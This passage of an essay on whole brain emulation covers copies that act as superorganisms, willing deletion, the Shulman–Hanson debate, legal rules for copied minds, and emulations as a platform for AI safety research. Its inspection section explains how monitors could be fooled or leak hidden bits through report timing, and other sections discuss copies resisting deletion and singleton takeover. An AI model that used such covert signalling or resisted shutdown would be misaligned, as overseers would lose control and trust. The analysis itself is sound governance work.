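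Countries that use these remedies also have to compete with countries that don't. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double in less than a month. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one doubles every 30 days while the other doubles every 33 because it protects its kinder citizens. After a year, the first economy will be more than twice as large as the second.

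## Groups of copies that act as one

Copies of one person can also compete as a group. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that such groups would come to make up most of the emulated population in an unregulated market. In his Oxford seminar, he compared them to colonies of social insects and to bodies made of cells.

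### What willing deletion makes possible

A worker's output varies over the day. Suppose an emulation works eight hours in every 24 and averages 60% of its best hourly rate, which is equivalent to 4.8 hours at its best. If its owners save its state at the best moment and start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, the same hardware can provide up to 24 hours of work at its best rate, or five times as much. Shulman expects a severalfold gain for tasks that take less than about an hour. This method requires deleting enormous numbers of copies. Members of a superorganism would accept this, but copies that cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape.

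That gain comes only once, but gains from experiments can accumulate. Owners could try different kinds of education on thousands of copies, or alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments are practical only if owners can delete failed copies and reuse the hardware. If each round of experiments raised output by 2%, 100 rounds would multiply it by about seven. Some improvements might work only on copies of the person used in the experiments. The more common these are, the further ahead a lineage can get by experimenting on itself, because its rivals cannot use the results.

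Whoever pays for the experiments has to earn the money back. If an improved worker copies herself freely, wages fall to running costs and her customers get nearly all the benefit. Patents and copyrights could help, but labor would be a much larger part of business costs than any program is today, so pirates would have far more to gain. Members of a superorganism could protect their profits without a court by not making extra copies, though this would not stop an outsider from stealing a saved state.

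Owners who have tested a saved state have some idea of the motives of every new copy made from it, so they need fewer guards and auditors. The copies could also trust one another enough to cooperate where no court can enforce a bargain, as in politics.

### Why sacrifice for a copy can spread

Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, gives the conditions under which natural selection favors sacrifice for relatives:

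$$rb > c.$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses by making the sacrifice, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an $r$ of 0.5, so $b$ must be more than twice $c$. Identical copies have an $r$ of 1, so $b$ only has to be larger than $c$.

Suppose an emulation gives up its hardware to another that can support 10% more copies with it, so that $c = 1$ and $b = 1.1$. Between copies, $rb$ is 1.1, so a willingness to make the sacrifice would spread, whereas between siblings $rb$ would be 0.55 and selection would work against it. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, the same reasoning explains why cells in a body give up their own reproduction. The rule does not depend on DNA. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that it accurately predicted when altruism arose among artificially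 evolved robots, even though they violated several of its usual assumptions.

*The Meaning of Death* explains that relatedness is measured relative to the average individual in the population. An emulation that helped others at random would therefore have an $r$ of zero toward them, even if most of them were its own copies, because its help would also go to rivals in proportion to their numbers. Hamilton's rule favors sacrifice directed at one's own copies, but it doesn't support kindness toward other lineages or biological humans.

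The rule also assumes that copies stay alike. A member that became selfish could live off the others' sacrifices and multiply. Animals limit this problem by growing from a single cell, so all their cells begin with the same genes. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, let two variants of a fungus evolve, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Cooperation remained high in the variant that could not fuse. In the variant that could, cooperation declined in every line and spore production fell threefold on average, because mutants that contributed less to the shared body did well when they fused with cooperators. A saved state could protect a superorganism as the single cell protects an animal, if the superorganism's owners keep returning to it.

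### Why a copy might refuse to die

Hamilton's rule predicts which dispositions will spread, but the first copies will want whatever their original wanted. If the original puts her own survival first, her copies will share that value but have conflicting aims, because "my survival" refers to a different individual for each copy.

Sharing more genes can have only a small effect on twins' willingness to die for each other. Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, asked 1,443 Spanish twins to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agreed that they would sacrifice their lives to save their twin. Identical twins averaged 7.91, and fraternal twins of the same sex averaged 7.44. The difference between women and men was more than twice as large. The twins answered by telephone and did not have to act on their answers.

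The small difference seems to come from how twins feel about each other. Vazquez and colleagues (2017) found that identical twins were more willing to make sacrifices for each other because they had a stronger sense of being one with their twin, which psychologists call identity fusion. Copies might feel this more strongly, since they would share memories as well as genes, but their memories would begin to differ as soon as they started running.

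Shulman suggests that some people's views about personal identity could make them accept deletion. Parfit, whose view of survival Shulman draws on, reported that once he stopped believing that identity is what matters, he cared less about his own death and more about other people's lives. Wilkinson (2023), in *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, doubts that Parfit's argument generally has this effect.

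The best evidence for that doubt comes from *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018), a study that included Tibetan Buddhist monastics. They denied more firmly than any other group that a lasting self exists, and 95% said this belief helped them cope with death. Yet they feared the destruction of the self more than any other group did. The researchers also asked people to imagine having a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months to live. About 72% of the monastics would have kept it even if it could give a stranger more than five years, compared with between 26% and 34% of Hindus, American Christians and nonreligious Americans.

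The study asked about a stranger rather than a copy, and none of the monastics were long-term meditators. Denying that a self exists is also different from believing that one survives in one's copies. But the study still suggests that owners should not rely on a volunteer's philosophy to predict how their copy will act when it is about to be deleted.

Training might work better. In *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues (2017) combined a mathematical model with eight studies of 2,836 people, including veterans, football fans and martial artists. They concluded that sharing painful experiences produces identity fusion, which can motivate people to fight and die for a group. Some effects were small. For example, supporting a losing football team correlated at only 0.12 with choosing to die for a fellow fan in an imaginary dilemma.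 The bond may also fade, as *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports. Owners could avoid this by saving a copy while the bond was strongest and starting every worker from that state.

Shulman points out that even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to want such training. Suppose Anna is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. She would want B to give up one hour of life if this gave C two. After the split, B will refuse unless it cares about C more than half as much as about itself. Anna would therefore like each copy to care about the other as much as about itself, and she can arrange this before the split. Ordinary experience could undo her work, because a copy that makes a sacrifice remembers its own loss but not the other copy's benefit.

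### A war that superorganisms might accept

Shulman imagines two powers, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care mainly about themselves. Either can destroy the other completely by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants.

For the self-concerned individuals, attacking means a 90% chance of death. Even if victory were certain, an individual would benefit only if life afterward were worth more than ten times as much as life at peace. A superorganism would care mainly about whether enough of it survived to pursue its aims. If its numbers doubled every month, it could recover from the loss of 90% of its members in $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ months, and it would also have the loser's resources. Shulman writes that losing those members would be no worse for it than everyday deletion and replacement.

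The example assumes that the strike is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it might fail, and that the attacker would then lose everything. If peace would leave each power with half of all future resources, and the superorganism cares only about its share, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is more than 50%. The superorganism can therefore still be deterred, but only by a threat to something it cannot replace, such as its last saved states or the factories that make its chips, and an enemy that understood this would target those.

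Individuals might also become less afraid of war if they kept backups in a safe place and regarded a restored backup as themselves, because they would expect to lose only their recent memories. Backups could therefore weaken deterrence even in a society with no superorganisms. A superorganism's aims also matter, since one that cared about the people on the other side would have a strong reason to avoid war regardless of its own losses.

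### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) separates and rejects two arguments in Shulman's paper, that evolution in general leads to superorganisms and that emulations are especially suited to forming them.

Hanson thinks the general argument treats values as a small file that any number of minds can easily store, but values may not be separable from the rest of a mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Successful species and organizations share values closely on a small scale, as in a single brain or a work team, and much less across a nation or the world. Even perfect agreement about values does not guarantee good coordination. If more sharing proved worthwhile, Hanson would expect groups somewhat larger than today's, not a single worldwide group.

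He objects that using a single template slows innovation. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. The copy with the best average performance across all jobs may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola's 2012 paper *Coalescing Minds* considers artificial connections between brains that could let minds share memories or even merge. If that worked between copies, the template could gain the specialists' knowledge, and the objection would be much weaker. But any changes in the specialists' values might be transferred too, so the owners would have to test the template again.

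Hanson also doubts that owners could make people much more loyal without losing something else. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted human minds to working in loyal teams, and making them even more loyal might make them less mentally agile.

Finally, Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would favor people who accepted such terms peacefully, whether or not they were devoted to a group. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from copies of other people, and applying the same rules among their own members would add little cost.

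He concedes that it will often be efficient to train one worker intensively and fill a whole range of jobs with copies of that worker, and that these copies will find it somewhat easier to coordinate. But he sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

Hanson concedes more in his later forecast, *The Age of Em*. He expects short-lived copies to do most of the work at a half to a third of the usual cost, though they give up the chance to learn from it. Emulations would think of ending such a copy as choosing not to remember part of their lives. Copies of one person would form a clan whose members trusted each other more than identical twins do, shared legal liability, and acted together in politics. But firms and cities would have to suppress favoritism within clans, which Hanson expects to cause more trouble than family favoritism does now. By 2016, the two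 disagreed less about whether copies would accept deletion than about how large and devoted their groups would become.

Contracts may also help such groups to form. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and co-authors (2026) propose companies that humans own but AIs run. They expect the AIs to share control only with others that have the same goals, because each company would own resources that its AIs need. If emulations behaved the same way, property rights could encourage copies with known loyalties to form groups.

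Hanson's reply is most convincing for ordinary work, where somebody else controls the hardware and can end a copy on schedule even if the copy changes its mind. It is less convincing for soldiers, police and system administrators, who might control the hardware themselves. A contract can restrain the people who enforce contracts only if some of them are willing to obey it. Loyalty is therefore most valuable in these jobs, where its misuse would also be most dangerous.

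### What experiments could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. The table lists tests that could help settle them once emulations exist, if society permits the tests.

| Disputed fact | Shulman | Hanson | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one template can serve many jobs | Yes, with extra saved states for longer tasks | It may do each job much worse than a specialist | Compare copies trained for one job with a copy trained for all of them |
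| Cost of keeping values alike | Low enough, with testing and resets | Possibly very high on a large scale | Give copies different jobs for a year and see whether inspectors can find those whose loyalties changed |
| Whether more loyalty reduces ability | Training could strengthen loyalty | It would probably cost something, such as agility | Train copies to different degrees of loyalty and give them unfamiliar problems |
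| Whether self-concerned copies accept deletion | They would prefer to escape | Many would keep to terms agreed beforehand | Count how many resist, and measure what it costs to stop them |

Until then, the best evidence is the history of human organizations, which supports Hanson's view about scale. This evidence is weak, though, because no firm or nation has been able to reset its members or staff itself with copies of one person.

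### Restraint and tyranny

Shulman expects superorganisms to make a singleton easier to form. A singleton could forbid the risky alterations that competition would otherwise force on everyone. It could also prevent a wasteful race into space, in which competing colonists would spend nearly everything they found on traveling faster. But it could impose terrible values on everyone, using a staff of copies whose loyalty never wavered. Shulman imagines enough copies to assign one to each of the other residents.

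At about $175 million a year per copy, that much surveillance would be impossible at first. But a ruler might need copies only in posts from which someone could organize a coup. Keeping 3,000 such posts filled around the clock would cost about $525 billion a year, which a large state could afford.

This danger remains even if Hanson is right about superorganisms. *The Age of Em* also predicts that strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, partly because rulers could run faster than their subjects and put short-lived copies in positions of trust. Such a ruler would need each copy to stay loyal for only a day, a much weaker requirement than lifelong devotion to a group.

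Each superorganism could restrain its own members, but competition would still put rival superorganisms under pressure to try risky alterations, and they might fear war less than individuals do. They could escape this pressure by agreeing to enforce common rules, perhaps with joint inspection teams. An early agreement would be more likely to preserve the values of the first people copied, but it would leave less time to discover that those people had been a bad choice. A late agreement would preserve whatever values had won the competition by then.

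## Laws and institutions for a society with copied people

Most legal rules assume that each person exists only once. One vote per adult is fair because nobody can become a thousand adults before an election, and prison deters crime because the person who commits a crime serves the sentence. Copying breaks both assumptions, even if every copy is decent and no superorganism forms.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) suggests testing any new rule by asking whether we would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit how fast people had children. Limiting how fast emulations copy themselves therefore need not be prejudice against software. The test assumes that neither a mind's hardware nor its origin affects its moral status.

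In their later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively offer many candidate rules. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if it stretched the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to cover beings it does not fit. A reply to that post calls the list the wreckage of an abandoned book. The criticism is weaker for emulations than for designed AI, because a copied person starts out with human needs and ideas of fairness.

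### Who owns a scan and who may copy it

A brain scan is a file until someone runs it, and whoever controls the file decides whether a person wakes up, how many times, and who they work for. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking. If so, it is hard to see why paying for the scan would entitle a company to sell the file like any other dataset, without that mind's consent.

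The law could instead let each emulation own its own file, but one copy of a person could then wipe out the other copies' profits. Imagine that 1,000 copies of an engineer each earn $100 a day more than they cost to run, and a rival firm offers one of them $1 million for the right to copy it without limit. The seller gets 27 years' worth of profit at once. The firm's new copies drive wages down to running costs, and the other 999 together lose more than $1 million in 11 days. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may have to restrict individual copies from selling the intellectual property they embody. That would protect the group but prevent each copy from taking its skills wherever it liked.

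*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments could ban attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. Because present scanning methods kill the person, a ban would have to protect the dead as well. Lawmakers would also have to decide whose consent counts once copies exist. If any copy can consent for all, the most careless one can decide for the rest, and it knows their passwords and secrets. If all must agree, one copy in a thousand can block the others. Letting each emulation authorize copies of its own present state avoids the deadlock but leaves the shared secrets exposed.

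### What a new copy is owed

In the interview with Live Science, Sandberg asks whether copies would start with equal shares of the original's property, and whether inactive backups would get a share too. Equal shares can leave everyone destitute. If someone with $1 million makes 999 copies, each of the thousand has $1,000. That would pay for three minutes of running time at $20,000 an hour, the lower running cost in the 2026 memo, and less than six weeks even at $1 an hour. If backups count, a debtor could assign most of a fortune to backups on a foreign server and tell creditors that only a thousandth of it was left, so creditors would need a right to collect from every copy or backup that received a share.

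Sandberg also asks what happens to contracts and marriages. If a contract binds both the original and the copy, a client who hired one lawyer for a year can demand two years' work. A simpler rule would keep existing contracts with one named individual and start the copy with none. But the copy would then be unmarried, even though it remembers the wedding as vividly as the original does.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that would-be parents of easily made children might have to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs. For an emulation whose needs cost $20,000 an hour, a fund earning 5% a year after inflation would have to hold about $3.5 billion to cover them indefinitely. At $1 an hour, it would have to hold about $175,000. The rule would have to specify how fast the emulation runs, because the maker could otherwise cut the required fund by 99.9% by running it at a thousandth of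 human speed, giving it less than nine hours of experience a year.

A public income for copies would cost their maker nothing, but the public could not keep paying it if copying were unlimited. Shulman and Bostrom add that a government trying to buy as much life as possible with the money would fund another year for a digital mind before another day for a human. They think a generous settlement is possible if digital minds make the world rich enough. Giving humans 0.01% of all resources and digital minds the rest might be at least 90% as good for ordinary humans as giving humans everything. The hard part is making such a settlement last when digital minds vastly outnumber humans.

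A copy would need more than money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes, as minimum standards, that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. A faithful human copy could do all of this unless somebody had altered it. However, a copy that could only say it wanted to leave would have much less freedom than one that could leave.

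### How copies would vote

Suppose one person in an electorate of 1,000 makes 999 copies of themselves and each copy gets a vote. The original and the copies would then hold 1,000 of the 1,999 votes, which is a majority.

Swinging a close election would take far fewer copies. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Running 538 copies for an hour, long enough to vote, would cost about $11 million even at $20,000 each. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

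**One vote per original.** Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their own voting power with them. The original and the 1,001 copies would then have one vote between them, so nobody could gain votes by copying. If 600 of the 1,002 favored a proposal, they would add about 0.6 votes for it and 0.4 against. But a copy that had lived separately for 30 years and now disagreed with its original about most things would still have only about a thousandth of a vote. In Hanson's forecast, where the copies of just 1,000 people earn most wages, nearly the entire workforce could share 1,000 votes while each retired biological human had a whole one. The rule also needs a clear original, and Bradley and Saad's Emma has none because she was averaged from thousands of brains.

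Every lawful copy could have a full vote if the state required approval before copying and limited the number of copies, for example through the reproductive permits that Shulman and Bostrom mention. But officials could favor copies of their own supporters. Suppose 510 of 1,000 citizens support the government. If it approves 30 copies a year, all of its supporters, its share of the vote rises from 51% to 57% in five years. A lottery or an equal quota for everyone would be harder to abuse. The state would also have to decide whether unlawful copies could vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting their political power to remove the incentive to make them, but this punishes the copies for what their makers did.

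Requiring an endowment for each copy makes buying an election with copies more expensive but does not prevent it. At $3.5 billion per copy, 1,001 copies would cost $3.5 trillion. At $175,000 per copy, they would cost about $175 million, which a billionaire could afford. The required endowment also shrinks as computing gets cheaper, so it offers the least protection when copying is easiest.

| Rule | Share held by the copier and 1,001 copies | What it protects best | Main weakness |
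|---|---|---|---|
| A vote for every copy | 1,002 of 2,001 | Equality between individuals | The fastest copier wins |
| One vote per original | 1 of 1,000 | Elections | Long-lived copies have almost no say |
| Approval before copying, with one copy each | 2 of 2,000, if everyone uses the permit and the extra 1,000 are never made | Elections and public funds | Officials can favor their supporters |
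| Endowment for each copy | 1,002 of 2,001, for those who can pay | The copies' welfare | Rich people can buy votes |

Endowments and shared votes solve different problems, so a society could use both. It could also give a copy a full vote once it had lived apart from its original long enough to become a different person. The wait would have to be measured in calendar time, since an emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience an 18-year wait in 66 days. Even then, someone could make 1,001 copies now and take over in 18 years, so the rule would still need a limit on copying.

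### Who answers for what a copy does

Sandberg asks whether every copy is guilty of what its original did before the copying. If copies aren't guilty, a murderer could have a destructive scan and live on as an innocent emulation, but if they all are, 1,001 copies could go to prison for one murder. Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies to the same person at different times, and suggest that copies may share rights and responsibilities, just as a person today is responsible for what they did last year. Sharing works well for compensation, which the copies can pay once and divide between them, but badly for prison, because 1,001 copies splitting a ten-year sentence would each serve less than four days.

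If a copy commits a crime after the copying, it seems fairer to punish only that copy, but it may no longer exist. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if members of a group are willing to sacrifice themselves, penalties may have to target the group's goals or whoever created its members. Holding a whole lineage liable would give its members a reason to watch one another. It would also give an enemy a reason to steal one copy and force it to commit crimes, so that the courts would bankrupt the rest.

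Investigators would first have to identify the culprit, but evidence that normally identifies a person, such as their voice, habits or private knowledge, would point equally to every recent copy. Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, warns that identical minds running in several places would complicate accountability, and that this could increase the risk of escalation if such minds made military decisions faster than humans can. Without reliable records of which copy ran where, a court might know that one of 1,001 copies was guilty but be unable to convict any of them. As Sandberg notes, the copies would be obvious witnesses because they know so much about each other. But a copy that testified about events before the split would also be testifying against itself.

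Borders make enforcement harder still. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an analysis of companies run entirely by algorithms. In some places, setting up a new company takes an hour and $70, and its owner can then copy the algorithm into it. If copies exist in three jurisdictions, a court that seizes the assets of one has no effect on the other two. A company run by emulations could also spread across jurisdictions this way, although moving an emulation would cost more than the $70 needed to set up a company.

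### Whether computers can be secured

Every rule so far assumes that people control their own computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilize relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal.

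Theft matters so much because it can feed itself. Thieves could run stolen copies of a talented hacker on stolen computers and use those copies to steal more computers. Let $a$ be the number of new data centers that attackers working from one hijacked data center capture per day, and $T$ the average number of days before its owner recovers it. The operation grows if

$$aT > 1.$$

Suppose attackers use each data center they hold to capture another every ten days. If owners recover theirs in eight days, $aT$, the average number of further captures per captured data center, is 0.8 and the operation dies out. If recovery takes 12 days, $aT$ is 1.2, and after 20 rounds the attackers hold about 38 times as many data centers as they started with. The attackers would ignore bonds, permits and quotas, and each copy they ran could be a kidnapping victim.

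Governments would also be tempted to attack digital populations. Bostrom and Shulman note that massacring a country's human population destroys its production, whereas an attacker who replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact gains that production. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley says that groups of emulations that fear each other may have an incentive to attack first. He adds that today a billionaire who leads badly will probably build an unsuccessful organization, but an emulation with a thousand times the resources could gain a thousand times the capacity by making copies that share its goals.

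The first emulations would be hard to steal. A file of 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes would take 12 to 24 days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Running it would take thousands of top-end chips, and someone would probably notice if that many went missing. Better compression and cheaper hardware would make theft easier, and an employee could avoid the network by copying the file onto disks and driving them away.

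Eckersley and Sandberg think that making the technology open would make it safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because it gives thieves the software they need to run stolen minds. Eckersley and Sandberg point to arguments that computers can be secured, so they tentatively favor open scientific methods and free, open-source software. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to get far ahead in secret, a worry that Eckersley raised in 2015 about AI development.

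AI has since made this harder to judge. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. As of late 2026, AI agents can break into real systems with little human direction. They can also find and repair flaws for defenders, and write computer-checked proofs that a program is free of certain kinds of error. Attackers probably benefit first, because they need only one unrepaired system, and many organizations are slow to repair theirs. Defenders may benefit more in the long run, although a proof covers only the properties someone specified and doesn't protect against bribed employees.

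This weakens the case for openness more in the final stages of the work than in the early ones. Software that could run a human copy would be very useful to a thief, unlike a better microscope or an open model of a fly, and nobody could recall it after publication. Its developers would therefore have good reason not to publish it until they knew how to secure the machines. AI has also made emulation less important to the problem, because someone who steals a data center today can fill it with ordinary AI agents, which cost far less to run than an emulation would.

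### Strict countries and lax ones

A country with sensible rules could still fall far behind one without them, because at the speeds Hanson expects, even slightly slower growth would soon produce a large gap. Shulman expects other countries either to abandon their own restrictions or to see the less regulated country spread its values, perhaps by force. A country might also struggle to enforce its restrictions at home without using emulated police officers.

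People could also avoid the rules by making their copies abroad. A country with strict rules could deny the vote to foreign-made copies, but those copies would still be people with needs, and deporting them might return them to their owners. It could tax goods made by emulations in countries with laxer rules, but this would help only while those countries needed its customers.

The pressure may be weaker than Shulman suggests. Hanson's growth rate is only a forecast, and factories for advanced chips take years to build. Few companies can make such chips, so the countries that host those companies could block sales to anyone who broke the rules. This would only delay the problem, since a lax country with enough money would try to build its own factories. It might also seek resources in space. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to unclaimed resources there could soon dwarf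 those without it, and they want new agreements to supplement the Outer Space Treaty.

Bostrom and Shulman prefer countries to act together. They worry that if the most ethically concerned countries or companies adopted rules so burdensome that they fell behind, the least concerned would take the lead. A country could still act alone on rules that would cost little compared with running the copies, such as recording which copies run where or requiring consent before a scan.

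### Inspectors from rival states

A treaty to limit copying is of little use unless each side can check what happens inside the other's computers. Bostrom and Shulman describe how such checks might work within one country. A digital inspector would get full access to a private computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of everything else.

Shulman extends the idea to rival states whose governments consist of copies from different superorganisms. Each inspection team would contain copies from every member state. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and all of them could examine everything the team saw. Each inspector would have a separate way to warn the outside world if the others cheated. Messages would be public, and kept short to make codes difficult. Owners would regularly reset the inspectors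 to their saved versions, so a country could admit them without fear of an enemy learning its secrets.

Shulman's teams are attractive because no state has to trust a foreign mind. Each state relies on its own copies, whose motives it has tested, to watch the others. Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that rival powers build together to enforce an agreement. These fail if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Hidden loyalties would be even harder to find in an emulation, since nobody designed its brain.

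The states would still have to trust the computer that the team runs on, since whoever built the chips might be able to show the inspectors a false world. Even short messages can leak secrets. If an inspector can choose any second of an hour in which to report that all is well, the timing alone can carry about 12 bits of hidden information ($\log_2 3{,}600 \approx 11.8$), so the inspectors would have to report at fixed times. Resetting the inspectors also makes them worse at their job, because noticing a slow violation may require remembering last month. They also can't examine computers they don't know about.

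Shulman hopes that such teams could eventually bind many superorganisms into a singleton, which could also become a permanent totalitarian state. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, once such a state had no serious rivals, it might need only enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a competing power, or leaving to settle uninhabited parts of space. It could then last for millions of years. 80,000 Hours counts stable totalitarianism among the worst possible outcomes of emulation.

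Joint teams are safer than one government's secret police as long as their members really represent different interests. This protection weakens as the coalition grows, because an inspector's warning is useful only if somebody outside can act on it. If every major power has joined and their leaders agree to share control, nobody outside is left to respond. Bostrom and Shulman would keep autonomous police and military forces under the joint control of several groups within society, which would give inspectors more groups to warn. Governments could also limit inspectors to a short list of offenses, such as unlawful copying, and make them forget any others they find.

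Another safeguard is to avoid deciding too much too early. Bostrom and Shulman are especially worried about permanent choices that would remove the will to reverse them. A treaty could expire after ten years unless its members renewed it, although a country that wanted to break it could spend those ten years preparing. Alternatively, its founders could make only the decision-making procedure permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that an institution could resist every kind of change except the decisions of certain people. If those people are the voters, the rules for how copies vote become crucial. A constitution that guaranteed democracy forever and gave each copy a vote would give permanent power to whoever copied themselves fastest.

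### What existing law covers

Lawmakers wrote the laws in force in late 2026 for other technologies, mainly conventional AI and headsets that record brain activity. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar protections in 2025. California's definition covers information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. It would include recordings from a living volunteer, but probably not an electron-microscope scan of a preserved brain, which measures structure. Colorado also protects data about the nervous system's properties and composition, but only if someone uses or intends to use the data to identify people.

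Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Such protection may not cover a scan of dead tissue. A destructive scan leaves its subject legally dead, and the European Union's main privacy law does not apply to data about the dead, although member states can add their own rules.

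Older cases about tissue offer little more help. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court held that a patient did not own the cells his doctors had removed and turned into a valuable cell line, though he could sue the doctors for failing to tell him their plans. Most American states also let relatives donate a dead person's body to research unless that person had refused. A court that followed these rules might let a family donate a brain for scanning and a company keep the file, without asking whether the dead person had wanted to be run as software.

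Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. A lawyer could argue that a copied human mind is not artificial, but all three states also deny personhood to inanimate objects, and a court might well decide that a computer is one. California defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. An emulation would easily fit that definition. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An emulation's owner would therefore have difficulty blaming the emulation.

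*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that digital people will have no legally protected rights by default, and these laws support that. After a destructive scan, the original's property would pass to their heirs. The emulation would probably own nothing and be unable to sign a contract or vote, so making copies would not add votes to an election. Gizmodo's article on Sandberg's talk raised the possibility that an unprepared society would treat a successful human emulation as a nonentity.

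An emulation that objected to its treatment would have to find a human or a company with grounds to sue. Tennessee treats a person's voice as property that can pass to their heirs, and since 2024 its law has covered imitations made with AI. If a company sold the services of an emulation that spoke in a dead person's voice, that person's heirs might have a claim against the company, but the emulation would not.

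## Whether brain emulation can come before other advanced AI, and what follows

Even emulations with excellent motives and sensible laws could do nothing for AI safety if they arrive after other advanced AI has already determined the outcome. How early emulation has to arrive depends on what people want it for.

### A platform for building safe AI

In a 2011 talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as a passing stage. The world could move from it, as from the present, to any of four lasting outcomes: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion, or an uncontrolled one. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. Salamon thought emulation probably makes the good outcomes more likely.

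The main reason is that fast emulations would have more time to think. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If the leader in an AI race had a similar lead and could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, the researchers would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to work on safety before anyone caught up.

Salamon gives two other reasons. As computers get faster, AI programs speed up relative to biological researchers, but not relative to emulated researchers running on the same computers. Emulations might take a longer view, since they could live for a very long time and would already have been through one radical change in technology.

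The thousandfold speed looks out of reach on present hardware. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo, puts the limit at about five times human speed. Its simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and every chip must finish one step before any chip can start the next, so at $N$ times human speed each step can take only $100/N$ microseconds. Holding the brain in memory requires about 20,000 chips, and each chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its 4.3 million neurons. At five times human speed, a step can take 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, a step can take only ten microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. The largest simulation the memo cites, a 2024 model of 86 billion simplified neurons, ran at about 1/120 of human speed.

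Purpose-built chips could raise the speed limit, but running an emulation a thousand times faster than a human brain would require a 200-fold improvement. Each step of the simulation would then last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 meters.

At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives each emulated researcher 20 years of thought, and less if building the emulation uses up part of the lead. At the memo's central running cost of $40,000 an hour, that comes to

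$$4 \times 8{,}760 \times \$40{,}000 \approx \$1.4\ \text{billion}$$

per researcher, or $140 billion for a team of 100. Hiring five times as many biological researchers would provide about as much work for far less money, although some research cannot be divided up that way. The memo's introductory note says that its appendices, which contain much of the detailed accounting, are mostly the work of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 200 to restore the 4,000 years.

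### Making emulations smarter

Emulated researchers could also try to become more intelligent without needing to understand how a brain produces intelligence. They could use Shulman's method of altering many copies and keeping the best, and test the copies on difficult problems. Salamon points out that if evolution could try variations on the brain, so can we, but warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

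Unlike in Hanson's labor market, researchers would be choosing the winners themselves, but by a test that says nothing about kindness. Suppose it takes 15 rounds to produce an emulation that understands its own brain well enough to make further changes safely, and each round has a 3% chance of damaging its concern for other people in a way that no test detects. The chance that this concern survives all 15 rounds is

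$$0.97^{15} \approx 63\%.$$

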